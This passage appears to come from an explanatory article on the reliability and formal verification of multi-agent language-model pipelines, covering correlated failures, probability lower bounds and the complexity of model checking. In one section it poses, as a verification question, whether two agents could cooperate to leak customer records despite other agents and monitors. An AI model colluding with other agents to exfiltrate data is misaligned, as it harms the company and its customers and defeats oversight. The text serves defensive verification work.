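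In a pipeline where every stage must succeed, shared failures raise the overall success rate. Two agents that each fail 10% of the time both succeed in 81% of cases if their failures are independent, and in about 89.5% if their failures overlap by 90%. In the experiment, both copies of Mistral Small succeeded in 59.7% of missions, compared with the 38.1% expected if their failures had been independent. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the success rate of a pipeline with positive dependence, but greatly overestimates the reliability of a backup.

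Two agents can both be needed for one goal while one backs up the other for a different goal. If a company sends out a report only after a writer finishes it and a reviewer approves it, both must do their jobs for the report to go out on time. But if the writer produces a false report, the reviewer can still stop it.

### A lower bound without independence

For a pipeline of *m* agents with success rates *p*1 to *p*m, the lowest possible chance that all succeed is the larger of zero and *p*1 + … + *p*m − (*m* − 1). This is a form of the union bound. It is zero for four components at 75%, because each could fail in a different quarter of the missions, so that every mission had one failure. The bound is zero whenever the average success rate is at most 1 − 1/*m*, which is 90% for ten agents.

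Engineers can get a tighter lower bound on how often all the agents succeed by measuring how often pairs of them succeed together. Suppose three agents each succeed in 60% of missions, and each pair succeeds together in 46.5%. The individual rates alone give a lower bound of zero for all three succeeding. With the pair rates, we know that the first agent succeeds while the second fails in 13.5% of missions, and the same is true of the first and third. Even if these two groups of missions never overlap, all three agents succeed in at least 60% − 13.5% − 13.5% = 33% of missions.

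Bhardwaj and colleagues automate this reasoning. Four agents have 16 possible combinations of success and failure. The program searches for the probabilities of these combinations that would make joint success as unlikely as the measured rates allow, within their margins of error. They applied it to 717 missions with four agents running on the same model. The success rates of single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 0.2455 on the probability of joint success. Adding the rates for every group of three raised the bound to 0.4116.

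All four agents had succeeded in 53.3% of those missions, so the bound was valid but conservative. When engineers can run the whole pipeline, as they could here, counting its successes gives a better bound, about 50% for these missions. The method is more useful when they have tested agents only in smaller groups. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of agents. The result applies only to the models, tasks and arrangement that the engineers measured.

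Fitting a standard statistical model to the failures can give false confidence. For the three agents above, one common model predicts that all three succeed in 39.2% of missions, although the true rate could be as low as 33%. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated that worst case and used the fitted model to calculate lower bounds that should have been correct 95% of the time. The bounds were correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in only 1% with 2,000, because the extra data gave a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

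### Why more agents make verification harder

Measurements cover only the missions that somebody ran, so engineers need a model checker to cover every possible run. Combining several agents brings back state explosion. Dantas and colleagues describe the step from one agent to several as a change in the kind of problem. Checking standard temporal properties of one agent takes polynomial time in the size of its model. For several agents that run together, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate models, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Contracts can avoid that exponential time for agents, as they do for chips, only if small assumptions are enough.

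Questions about what agents could achieve by cooperating are harder still. For example, an engineer might ask whether two agents have a strategy for getting customer records out of the company no matter what the other agents do. If the agents can't see everything about one another but remember all they have observed, such questions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer all of them correctly. The survey considers these conditions the realistic case for language-model agents.

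An engineer can often ask a simpler question: can any sequence of permitted tool calls leak the records? This question ignores the agents' strategies and treats their choices as free inputs. If the tools and monitors have finitely many states, a model checker can in principle answer the question. The survey found only two studies that verified systems of several agents, and both merged the whole system into one state machine. Dantas and colleagues list contracts between agents as a direction for future research.
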